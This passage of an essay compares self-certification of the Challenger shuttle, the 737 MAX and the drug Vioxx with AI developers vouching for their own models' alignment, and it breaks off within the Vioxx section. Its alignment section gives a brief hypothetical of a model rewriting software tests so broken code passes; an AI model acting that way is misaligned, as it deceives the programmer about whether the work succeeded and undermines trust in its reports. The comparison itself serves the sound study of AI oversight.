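# Manufacturer self-certification in aviation and medicine as a precedent for AI alignment claims

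## How rockets, drugs, aircraft and AI models come to be declared safe

Before a rocket flies, a drug goes on sale or an airliner carries passengers, someone has to declare it safe. The people best placed to do that usually work for the organisation that made it. They designed and tested it, but they also have a stake in the answer, so others need a way to confirm their judgment. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now vouch for their own models in much the same way, and spaceflight, medicine and aviation have a longer record of what can go wrong. Insiders had vouched for the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a dispute over the O-ring seals in its boosters; for the painkiller Vioxx, which the drug company Merck withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks; and for the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, which had two crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

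In self-certification, a maker declares that its own product meets a safety standard, and others accept the declaration without a full outside check. In delegated certification, a regulator authorises a maker's employees to make official safety findings on the regulator's behalf. An independent check is done by someone who does not answer to the maker and can see enough evidence to reach a different conclusion. This excludes the maker's employees, even those who have seen all the evidence, and outsiders who see only the maker's summary.

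Access to the evidence matters as much as the examiner's independence. In an invented example, a rope-maker tells a climbing club that her new rope will still hold a falling climber after ten years of use. She has snapped hundreds of samples and aged others in an oven, and she climbs on the rope with her own children. She is sincere, and nobody knows more about the rope. But the oldest length of it is two years old, her test equipment is in her workshop, and she keeps her results private to protect them from competitors. The club can hang weights from a new rope, but a rope that will weaken too much with age would pass that test too. She may be right. The club cannot distinguish her from an equally honest rope-maker who has misjudged how the fibres age.

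### Clearing a shuttle, a drug and an airliner

In the 1980s NASA, the US space agency, cleared each shuttle launch through a series of reviews that began with its contractors. Each contractor held an internal review, as its contract required, and signed a certificate that the parts it was responsible for were ready to fly. Project managers at NASA's field centres reviewed the contractors' work at Level III, and the managers of the whole shuttle programme did so at Level II. At Level I the associate administrator for space flight chaired the Flight Readiness Review, about two weeks before launch. Managers met again the day before launch to close out unfinished actions, and a Mission Management Team stayed on call from 48 hours before liftoff. NASA staff described this sequence to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the disaster in 1986.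 A chart in the commission's hearing records lists seven levels of review for the booster rockets alone, the lowest of them under a senior vice president of the contractor. No regulator outside NASA had to approve the launch. The many levels also gave less assurance than their number suggests, because each worked largely from what the level below had passed up, and a concern left out near the bottom could fail to reach any of the levels above.

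In the United States, an outside regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), judges a new drug on evidence produced by its sponsor. The sponsor is the company or body that pays for a drug trial and usually designs it and holds the data. It first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people. The FDA's *Drug Approval Process* gives typical numbers of 20 to 80 healthy volunteers in the first phase, hundreds of patients in the second and thousands in the third. The sponsor then submits its animal and human data, its analyses, and details of how it makes the drug. A team of FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists reviews the submission and approves the drug if its benefits outweigh its known risks. The agency generally expects two well-designed trials, so that chance or bias in one does not decide the result.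 According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, its drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself". FDA reviewers can reanalyse the sponsor's numbers and disagree with its conclusions, but it is harder for them to answer questions that the sponsor did not study in its trials.

Aviation divides approval into three certificates. A type certificate is government approval of an aircraft design. A production certificate permits a manufacturer to build that design in quantity, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) explains. An airworthiness certificate approves an individual aircraft as built to the approved design and safe to fly. The type certificate matters most, because any design flaw the regulator misses will be present in every aircraft built to that design. A manufacturer that alters an existing model can apply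 for an amended type certificate, which avoids a substantially complete new investigation. Where a design has novel features that existing rules do not cover, the regulator can write "special conditions" for it, and it has relied on them more as flight controls have become more automated.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, does not do most of the testing behind a type certificate. *FAA Aviation Certification* (Elwell, 2019), testimony to a congressional committee by the FAA's then deputy administrator, describes four stages. The FAA settles the certification basis, meaning the rules that the design must meet, and agrees a plan with the applicant. Analysis and testing follow, and the FAA makes the final decision. The applicant must show that the design complies, and its own employees may also make official findings that it does. They do so as authorised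 representatives of the FAA under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme through which the FAA delegates certification work to companies such as Boeing. Elwell put the delegated share of analysis and testing at about 94% and described that work as routine and lower in risk.

The Associated Press' *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019) called the arrangement a "self-certifying program". Elwell told the committee that "delegation is not self-certification", because the FAA keeps oversight and makes the key decisions. He had a good legal case, since the FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate, and can reverse decisions made by a company's representatives. In practice, the difference between delegation and self-certification depends on how closely FAA staff examine the work. They choose where to involve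 themselves after reading the applicant's own design descriptions and project plans, so a maker that describes a risky system as routine can influence which work the FAA leaves to the maker.

### Why regulators let makers vouch for themselves

Delegation is much older than the 737 MAX. US aviation agencies relied on private individuals to help examine and test aircraft as early as the 1920s, and in the 1940s they set up programmes to appoint engineers employed by manufacturers. The FAA created the ODA programme in 2005, moving from appointing individuals towards authorising whole companies. Other regulators also delegate. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* gives the example of the US Department of Agriculture, which handed some parts of hog inspection to slaughterhouse employees.

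The most defensible reason for letting manufacturers certify their own products is expertise. Engineers who have spent years on a flight-control system understand it better than an official who reads about it in a file. A regulator that wanted equal knowledge would have to hire the same engineers, which it often cannot do. According to Brookings, the FAA has struggled to attract and keep engineers because companies such as Boeing pay more.

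The FAA says it needs designees (its word for the outside people and organisations that act for it) because it lacks the resources to keep up with a growing industry. In 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA's certification branch had about 1,350 staff and an annual budget of about $260 million to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers. The Seattle office that dealt mainly with Boeing's airliners had about 40 people. Elwell told lawmakers in March 2019 that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to take over all the delegated work, the Associated Press reported. Those additions are roughly seven times the branch's 2021 staff and budget. Elwell was defending delegation after two crashes and had a strong incentive to choose a large number, but even a third of his estimate would have more than tripled the branch's staff and budget.

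Speed is another reason to delegate. A company that has to wait for a government engineer to witness each routine test will deliver later, and its customers and members of Congress will hear about the delay. A 2018 law directed the FAA to cut certification delays, partly by making full use of its power to delegate. The FAA has also long argued that delegating routine work, such as checking door latches, gives its officials more time for systems that nobody has built before.

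Supporters of delegation can also point to results. Elwell told the committee that US commercial airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in ten years and more than 90 million flights. That figure excludes both MAX crashes, which happened abroad. Some analysts add that aircraft makers have little to gain from cutting corners, because a crash tends to come soon, investigators examine it closely, and the manufacturer gets the blame. Brookings reports this argument but doubts it, because commercial pressure on Boeing seems to have outweighed the fear of a crash. The argument is weaker still where harm is slow or hard to trace. If a drug makes heart attacks somewhat more common, for example, no single patient's death shows that the drug was the cause.

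Brookings finds that delegation is most likely to fail when the company has reason to withhold information, when the product is too complex for a thinly staffed agency to follow, and when the company has political influence over the agency. It does not conclude that regulators should stop delegating. But complexity and short staffing are also the main reasons to delegate, which is a problem for defenders of the practice, because a regulator needs the manufacturer's help most when it is least able to judge that help.

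### Alignment and alignment claims

Developers train an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, on enormous amounts of data and adjust it until it behaves as they want. They do not write out its behaviour line by line, so inspectors have no blueprint to compare with the finished product, and nobody can read the model's aims from its code. Developers infer those aims from tests and from still imperfect methods of examining what happens inside the model.

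Alignment is the match between what a model pursues and what the people who build and use it intend. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair software so that it passes its tests. A model that rewrites the tests so that the broken software passes has an alignment problem, because it satisfies the wording of the request but not its purpose, which was to get working software. A model that tries to repair the software and fails has a skill problem instead. The distinction matters more as developers give models longer tasks and more freedom to act, because a skilled model with the wrong aim can do more damage than an unskilled one.

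An alignment claim is a developer's statement that a model pursues intended goals and will not seriously act against its developers' or users' wishes. Developers publish these claims in system cards and risk reports. An alignment claim is broader than most claims about an aircraft or a drug because it covers what the model will do in situations that no tester has tried, including ones where the model could gain by misbehaving. Outsiders can question a released model, but they can see the training records, the unreleased versions and most of the test results only if the developer chooses to share them.

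AI developers make alignment claims without any government approval comparable to an aircraft's type certificate. The FAA sets the rules before the applicant tries to meet them, then decides whether it has. No regulator has done either for alignment. The developer largely decides what counts as aligned enough, runs most of the tests and announces the result. An alignment claim is therefore closer to self-certification than to the delegated certification for which critics attacked the FAA, because a regulator that delegates still controls the standard and can withdraw the authority it delegated.

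### Four questions for any safety claim

Cases as different as a booster seal, a painkiller and a language model can be compared first by what insiders knew. Knowledge is spread across an organisation, so an engineer may have a worrying result that the manager who signs the certificate has never seen, or has seen only in a softened version. Better tests were the remedy if nobody knew of the danger, but if somebody knew and could not get the message through, more testing would only have produced more results that the decision-makers did not read.

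Rules on what outsiders can see differ considerably. A sponsor that applies to sell a drug must give the FDA all the relevant data it has collected. An FAA engineer may see a delegated system mainly through documents that the manufacturer's staff wrote and its representatives approved. The volume of material is a poor guide to how well outsiders are informed, because they can receive thousands of pages without the one test result that would have changed the answer.

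Someone must also have had the power to stop the trial, flight or release. The FDA can halt a trial already under way by ordering a clinical hold. According to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, it can do this whenever it cannot confirm that the risk to patients is reasonable. The sponsor must then answer the concern. The FAA can refuse a type certificate, and according to its *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*, it can revoke the airworthiness certificate of an aircraft that no longer matches its approved design or is unfit to fly. Such power is of little use unless the person who holds it also knows about the problem. Officials may not know, and managers may overrule the engineers who do. When an AI model needs no approval, the power to hold it back lies mostly with the company that wants to release it.

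Finally, it is seldom simple to say who paid the checker. Boeing pays the salaries of its authorised representatives, although the FAA regards them as legally distinct from Boeing while they act for the FAA. FDA reviewers are government employees, but since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that add to the agency's budget, and in return the agency has accepted time limits for its reviews. On the shuttle, NASA paid the contractors whose signatures it needed, so a contractor who refused to sign was disappointing a customer. These arrangements show whom a checker would have displeased by refusing approval and what the checker might have lost, but not whether a given checker was dishonest.

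## The Challenger launch decision and NASA's safety offices, 1977 to today

Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, was one of the contractors whose signature NASA needed before every launch. It had won the contract, worth an estimated $800 million, in 1973, mainly because its bid was the lowest. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four on design, but officials judged that the weaknesses would be easy to correct. Thiokol answered to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which had never managed a solid-fuel rocket before.

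### A joint that opened under pressure

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Where two cases met, the rim of one fitted into a slot in the other, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran round the joint to keep the burning gas in. Engineers called these field joints because crews assembled them at the launch site. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure would push on the putty and the air trapped behind it, forcing the first (primary) ring into the gap to seal it. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was meant to seal the joint.

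In a 1977 test, Thiokol pumped water into a motor case to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel held, but the joint bent open by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch, although the company's analysis had predicted that it would close. Thiokol's engineers did not believe that this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems, and they scheduled no tests to check.

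Marshall's engineers disagreed at once. In October 1977, more than eight years before the accident, Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable and recommended a redesign. He then drafted two memos for his branch chief, John Miller, to sign. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure", and the second, a year later, called Thiokol's position completely unacceptable. The commission found no reply to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received either memo. Ray also visited an O-ring manufacturer, whose staff told him the gap was larger than any in their experience.

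NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle. In November 1980 it put the joint in category 1R, for parts with a backup, although it acknowledged in the entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor passed 40% of its maximum pressure. After further tests, Marshall moved the joint to category 1, for parts with no backup, in December 1982. NASA's rules required a backup for such systems, so the shuttle needed a waiver to keep flying. A headquarters official signed one in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst combinations of dimensions, and some of their paperwork listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

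### How each flight's damage became acceptable

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight. The commission traced the condition of the rings from that flight onward and how the standard for judging them changed.

| Flight | Joint temperature | What inspectors found | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion 0.053 inches deep in a field joint's primary ring | Did not raise it at the top-level review for the next flight |
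| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Eroded primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted some erosion as within a calculated limit |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Soot past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat damage to a secondary ring | Called the risk acceptable because exposure was brief and there was a second ring |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle joint's primary ring that had never sealed, and an eroded secondary ring | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it each time |
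| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Soot past the primary rings in two field joints | Did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |

The erosion limit that managers adopted in 1984 came from Thiokol. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed, a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable depth to 0.125 inches. But the nozzle ring on flight 51-B eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only if the primary ring sealed, and this one had not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, replied that the analysis's failure for the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the similar analysis for the field joints.

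Mulloy's explanation was that the leak test before that flight had used too little pressure, so the putty had hidden a faulty ring. NASA therefore raised the test pressure, but the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas came through them at ignition. As the test pressure on the nozzle joint rose in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Both NASA and Thiokol knew the test could contribute to the erosion, but they kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure each joint could pass.

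Mulloy imposed the launch constraint in July 1985 and also had the authority to waive it, which he did for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. NASA's procedures required project managers to report such constraints to Level II, the managers of the whole shuttle programme, but they apparently never learned of this one. In December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, recommended closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system although nobody had solved it. When the chairman asked him why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, which Mulloy later called an error.

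Thiokol's own engineers had become alarmed by then. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, warned his vice-president in July 1985 that a repeat of the 51-B failure in a field joint could kill a crew. In tests earlier that year, engineers had squeezed a ring between plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint would move at ignition. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. The secondary ring had only a fraction of a second to seal. Thiokol set up a task force in August, but Robert Ebeling, one of its members, began an October report with the word "HELP!" because other departments were delaying the work. Ebeling came to think that the company should stop shipping motors. He told colleagues on the task force, but later regretted that he had not told anyone with the power to stop the shipments.

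### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Thiokol's engineers learned at about 2:30 p.m. Florida time on the day before the launch that temperatures in the twenties were forecast. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F. Ebeling called a meeting, where the engineers agreed that the launch would be far outside both their flight experience and the range they had qualified the booster for. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center, asked them for a recommended temperature and their reasons. He wanted this to be an engineering decision.

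The first telephone conference began at 5.45 pm, and participants understood Thiokol's position differently. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, thought the company was advising delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme at Level II. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed examination. Reinartz told the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

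The main conference began at 8.45 pm, with Thiokol's engineers in Utah, Marshall's in Alabama, and managers from both at Kennedy. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. By the time gas got past it, the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to work. He compared pushing a cold ring into the gap to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Someone asked him to quantify the danger, and he could not. Someone else pointed out that soot had also passed the rings on flight 61-A, at 75°F, so cold seemed a poor explanation. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the hardware from both flights, and that the soot from the cold one was blacker and there was much more of it. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then presented the company's advice not to launch below 53°F.

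Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, the vice-president who signed Thiokol's flight certificates, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then argued that the data did not change the accepted case for flying with one working seal, and that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. People with him at Kennedy also recalled him complaining that the shuttle might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so at that point Thiokol's refusal was enough to stop the flight.

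Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the caucus lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint for the executives, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw he was persuading nobody. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed.

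Lund told the commission why he had changed his mind. In all his earlier dealings with Marshall, he said, the company had had to defend its claim that the booster was ready. That evening he found himself trying to prove that it would fail, and he could not do so absolutely. He realised only days later that the roles had switched. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had influenced him much, but Boisjoly and Lund both said they felt that the burden of proof had shifted.

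Meanwhile, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy. He doubted that every part of the booster was qualified even to 40°F, and told them he would not want to explain such a launch to a board of inquiry. When the conference resumed at about 11 pm, Kilminster read a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later told the commission that he had already done all he could, and that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide.

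Within the hour Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about high waves at sea, which might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the seals a Level III matter that the project had resolved without breaking any launch rule. At about 5 am they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, who was outside the formal chain for launch decisions, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had settled it. Lucas told neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the official at the top of the chain. At 9 am the mission managers discussed ice on the launch pad, but apparently not the seals. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said they would not have launched below 53°F if they had known. Challenger lifted off later that morning and broke apart 73 seconds into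 the flight, killing its crew of seven.

### What the earlier flights showed about cold

When the participants argued about temperature that night, they compared flights that had come back with damage. Seven had damage to their field joints, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. On a graph, those seven form a rough U, with the most damage at the two ends, so cold seems to make no difference. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley wrote in a 1989 paper that these data played an important part in the discussion (Cherry's teaching handout *Challenger* reprints the introduction). According to Stanford's *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, however, two Thiokol employees produced a table of the damaged flights only after the accident, to illustrate the reasoning. The exchange about flight 61-A shows that people did reason this way, whether or not anyone had drawn the graph.

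A graph of only the damaged flights hides the pattern with temperature because it leaves out the undamaged flights, nearly all of which were warm. The commission counted damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. One pair of boosters had sunk, so inspectors could examine those from only 23 flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250.

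Leak-test pressure could also explain the damage, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the pressure for field joints. But among the 15 flights after that change, damage occurred on all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warm ones. An outside committee that later audited NASA's handling of shuttle hazards tested both explanations together. In the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, it reported a clear effect of temperature on field-joint erosion and no statistically significant effect of pressure.

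Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, a method that fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of an event. If *p* is the chance that a given primary O-ring suffers damage and *T* is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the curve fitted to their data is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *T*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of damage. Each degree warmer lowers those odds by about 11%. On this curve, the chance of damage to any one ring is about 3% at 75°F and 26% at 53°F. At 31°F, the temperature for Challenger's launch, the University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* calculates an 82% chance, which would mean damage to about five of the six field joints.

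That 82% is much less certain than it looks. The coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer, so the estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape at temperatures where nobody had any observations. Uncertainty in the fit gives a 95% range of roughly 16% to 99%. The National Academies committee, which modelled erosion alone, estimated 95% at 31°F, with a 90% interval from 50% to 100%. The estimate also depends heavily on one flight. Stanford shows that it rises to 96% without 61-A, the warm flight that had seemed to refute Boisjoly. Gas got past the rings on that flight without eroding them, which is some reason to treat it separately, but such reasons are easier to find after an accident.

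Damage to a ring could destroy a shuttle only if several other failures followed, so the National Academies committee multiplied the probabilities of each step. It put the chance of erosion in a joint's primary ring at 95%, the chance that gas would get past an eroded ring at 29%, and the chance that the gas would then erode the secondary ring at 29%, which gives about 8% per joint. The last step was the failure of the eroded secondary ring. None had failed on an earlier flight, but so few had eroded that the committee saw no solid statistical evidence either way. If the chance of that failure was one in four, the committee's range for losing at least one of the six joints was about 1% to 12%. The committee offered this calculation as an illustration of method. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reached a higher figure, at least 13% at 31°F, and estimated that waiting for 60°F would have cut the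 risk to about 2%.

None of this could have given Mulloy the proof he was asking for. But it would have given Boisjoly a number when someone asked him for one, and even a very uncertain number would have shown that the cold flights should not be grouped with the warm ones.

NASA's managers thought the shuttle was far safer than working engineers did. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Engineers put it at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000, he wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The shuttle program flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights.

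A summary in NASA's record of the commission's hearings suggests how such confidence could persist despite the evidence. According to the summary, only 6 of 171 field joints showed erosion, and the primary ring sealed every time. Both statements could be accurate and still mislead, because they combine warm joints with cold ones and count a damaged seal as a success if it held. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn seems to show that the next will be safe.

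### Failed communication or accepted damage

The commission, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, blamed a flawed decision process. It concluded that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that the officials who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it had they known all the facts. The evidence is strong. Soon after a long argument about seals, Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich about parachutes but didn't mention the argument. A year earlier, Thiokol had written an 18-page analysis of the damage on flight 51-C, which included a warning about cold. By the time it reached Level I, the top of the review chain, it had been cut to one page that didn't mention temperature.

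The sociologist Diane Vaughan read the same history differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers knowingly breaking safety rules under pressure, but concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. Waivers, for instance, were a routine, documented way to fly with a known hazard. She called what had happened the normalisation of deviance, a term some writers on AI safety have since borrowed. It means the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Each time, engineers and managers had found a reasonable argument for accepting slightly more damage, and that damage then became the standard for judging the next flight. *Power to Explore* (1999), Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring's NASA history of Marshall, is closer to Vaughan's account than to the commission's. It describes people who had studied the joint for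 years and come to trust it, and gives more weight to their mistaken technical judgment than to concealment.

The best test of these accounts is what senior officials did when they received the information. In March 1984, officials at the Level I review heard about the erosion on flight 41-B and approved the next launch. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of erosion so far. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as the most critical problem, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Headquarters did not ground the shuttle, although the commission later judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Better communication alone had therefore not been enough to stop the flights, which supports Vaughan's account.

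Vaughan's claim that managers kept to the rules needs some qualification. Mulloy's project was required to report its launch constraint to Level II and did not. The 1983 waiver bypassed the formal board that should have considered it, although the board's representatives signed the document. The August briefing's conclusions also did not mention cold, the risk that mattered most in January.

Aldrich's testimony to the commission suggests that the two explanations are connected. News of O-ring erosion apparently failed to reach him partly because the people below him had come to see it as normal. Project managers had to log every flight anomaly and send it to his office for formal closure. When he checked the files after the accident, he found no such reports on erosion, because the booster project had stopped regarding it as an anomaly. A new reporting line alone would not have fixed this.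 Someone outside the project also needed the authority to ask why it was accepting damage that its designers had never expected.

### Safety offices after Challenger and Columbia

The commission recommended both kinds of remedy. In 1986 NASA set up a headquarters safety office under an associate administrator who reported directly to the head of the agency. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, oversaw the redesign of the boosters. The new field joint had a metal lip to limit how far it could open, a third O-ring, and heaters to keep the rubber warm. The outside review worked for the hardware, in that no booster joint caused another accident after shuttles began flying again in September 1988.

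Changing how NASA judged risk was harder. The National Academies committee objected that a 1987 NASA scheme for ranking hazards used terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely" without defining them. "Very unlikely" appeared to mean about one in a million in one column and could mean one in a hundred in another, so two engineers with the same evidence could rank the same hazard differently. The committee asked for numbers, with a written justification for each. It also showed by example that a part with a backup could be riskier than one without, if the backup was unreliable and crews seldom checked it. *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, an opinion article published in The Scientist in the same period, argued that neither organisation had adequately re-examined its approach.

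On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, and another seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an outside panel that reported that August, found that foam had come loose on more than 80% of the flights for which it had pictures. NASA's requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the shuttle, but after many safe landings managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The board found that engineers once again had to prove that a situation was unsafe.

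The headquarters safety office had existed for 17 years by then, but the board found that it had no direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. Even if those staff reported on paper to the top of NASA, they depended for funding on the programme they were examining. The board concluded that NASA still lacked the independent safety function that the Rogers Commission had called for. It recommended a separate technical authority, funded from outside the programme, that would be responsible for the engineering requirements and decide on every waiver, which would have prevented Mulloy from waiving his own constraint.

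NASA opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. Its specialists run their own tests and analyses on problems in any programme, and any employee can ask it to look into a concern. The agency also created technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. These officials report and are funded separately from the programmes they examine, and a programme manager needs their agreement to depart from a requirement. Staff who disagree with a decision can file a formal dissent and take it as far as NASA's administrator.

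These are much stronger protections than Boisjoly and Ray had. A technical authority does not need a programme manager's approval to keep its funding, and engineers no longer have to rely on a superior to pass on their memos. These protections still fall short of an independent check when NASA is the maker, because the technical authorities and the centre's staff all work for the agency, although they are outsiders when the maker is a contractor.

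### Dissent on Starliner and Artemis II

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. It leaked helium on the way, and five of its thrusters failed temporarily as it approached the station. Boeing argued that it could bring the crew home safely. Some NASA engineers doubted that anyone understood the failures well enough to predict how the thrusters would behave on the return. In August, NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty, and its administrator, Bill Nelson, cited the two lost shuttles in explaining why. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

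The decision on Starliner's return was the reverse of the 1986 teleconference. The contractor favoured going ahead, but the dissenters prevailed, and uncertainty was enough for NASA to refuse. The earlier decisions on Starliner look less reassuring, because NASA had launched two people on a spacecraft whose thrusters it did not fully understand. In February 2026 NASA released an investigation of the flight and classified it in the agency's most serious category of mishap. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's administrator, said the failures of leadership and decision-making were more troubling than the hardware failures.

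NASA flew four astronauts round the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026 despite outside objections to the heat shield of their Orion capsule. On an uncrewed test in 2022, Orion's heat shield had lost charred material in ways engineers had not predicted. NASA traced this to gas trapped inside the shield. It decided to keep the same design for Artemis II and change the re-entry path to reduce the damage. An independent review team supported NASA's account of the cause. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and NASA engineer, objected publicly that the agency did not understand the problem well enough to rely on its predictions. Isaacman invited him and other outside critics to examine the evidence with NASA's engineers in January 2026, but Camarda was not persuaded.

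The crew returned safely, but by Feynman's argument that alone cannot show that Camarda was wrong, since the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident had also ended safely. The better evidence for NASA's decision is that the people responsible for it heard the full objection and answered it before the launch, an opportunity Moore and Aldrich never had in 1986.

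## Vioxx and the trials its maker ran, 1999 to 2004

Everyone watching Challenger break apart knew at once that something had failed, but researchers could detect the harm from Vioxx only by comparing large groups of people who took the drug with similar people who did not. Merck ran the main trials that allowed such comparisons, and it decided what they would measure.

### A painkiller designed to spare the stomach

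Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist, had estimated that this bleeding killed about 16,500 Americans a year, and he repeated the figure at the hearing recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). The older drugs block two related enzymes. COX-1 helps maintain the stomach lining and lets platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, clump together. COX-2 contributes to pain and swelling. Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to block only COX-2. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so safety was its main selling point.

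The same selectivity was a reason to worry about the heart. Thromboxane, which platelets make with the help of COX-1, promotes clots, while prostacyclin, which depends on COX-2, helps prevent them. A drug that blocked only COX-2 could reduce prostacyclin and leave thromboxane untouched. In a study that Merck sponsored in 1996 and 1997, Vioxx roughly halved the traces of prostacyclin in healthy volunteers' urine. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) reports that Merck officials then sought to soften the academic authors' suggestion that such drugs might encourage clots, and that the authors changed their wording. Krumholz's group had worked for patients who were suing Merck, which gave them access to the company's documents but put them on one side of the dispute.

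Aspirin prevents heart attacks by stopping platelets from clumping, and the older painkillers have a similar but weaker effect. In November 1996, Merck's scientists had already discussed a milder version of the problem, in which patients on Vioxx might have more heart attacks than patients on an older drug simply because they lacked this protection. In e-mails from February 1997, they considered how a trial might handle it. Berman's *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* reports that one of them, Briggs Morrison, warned that barring aspirin from the trial would lead to more clots and "kill [the] drug". Alise Reicin, who later helped to run Merck's largest Vioxx trial, suggested leaving out people with existing heart disease, so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

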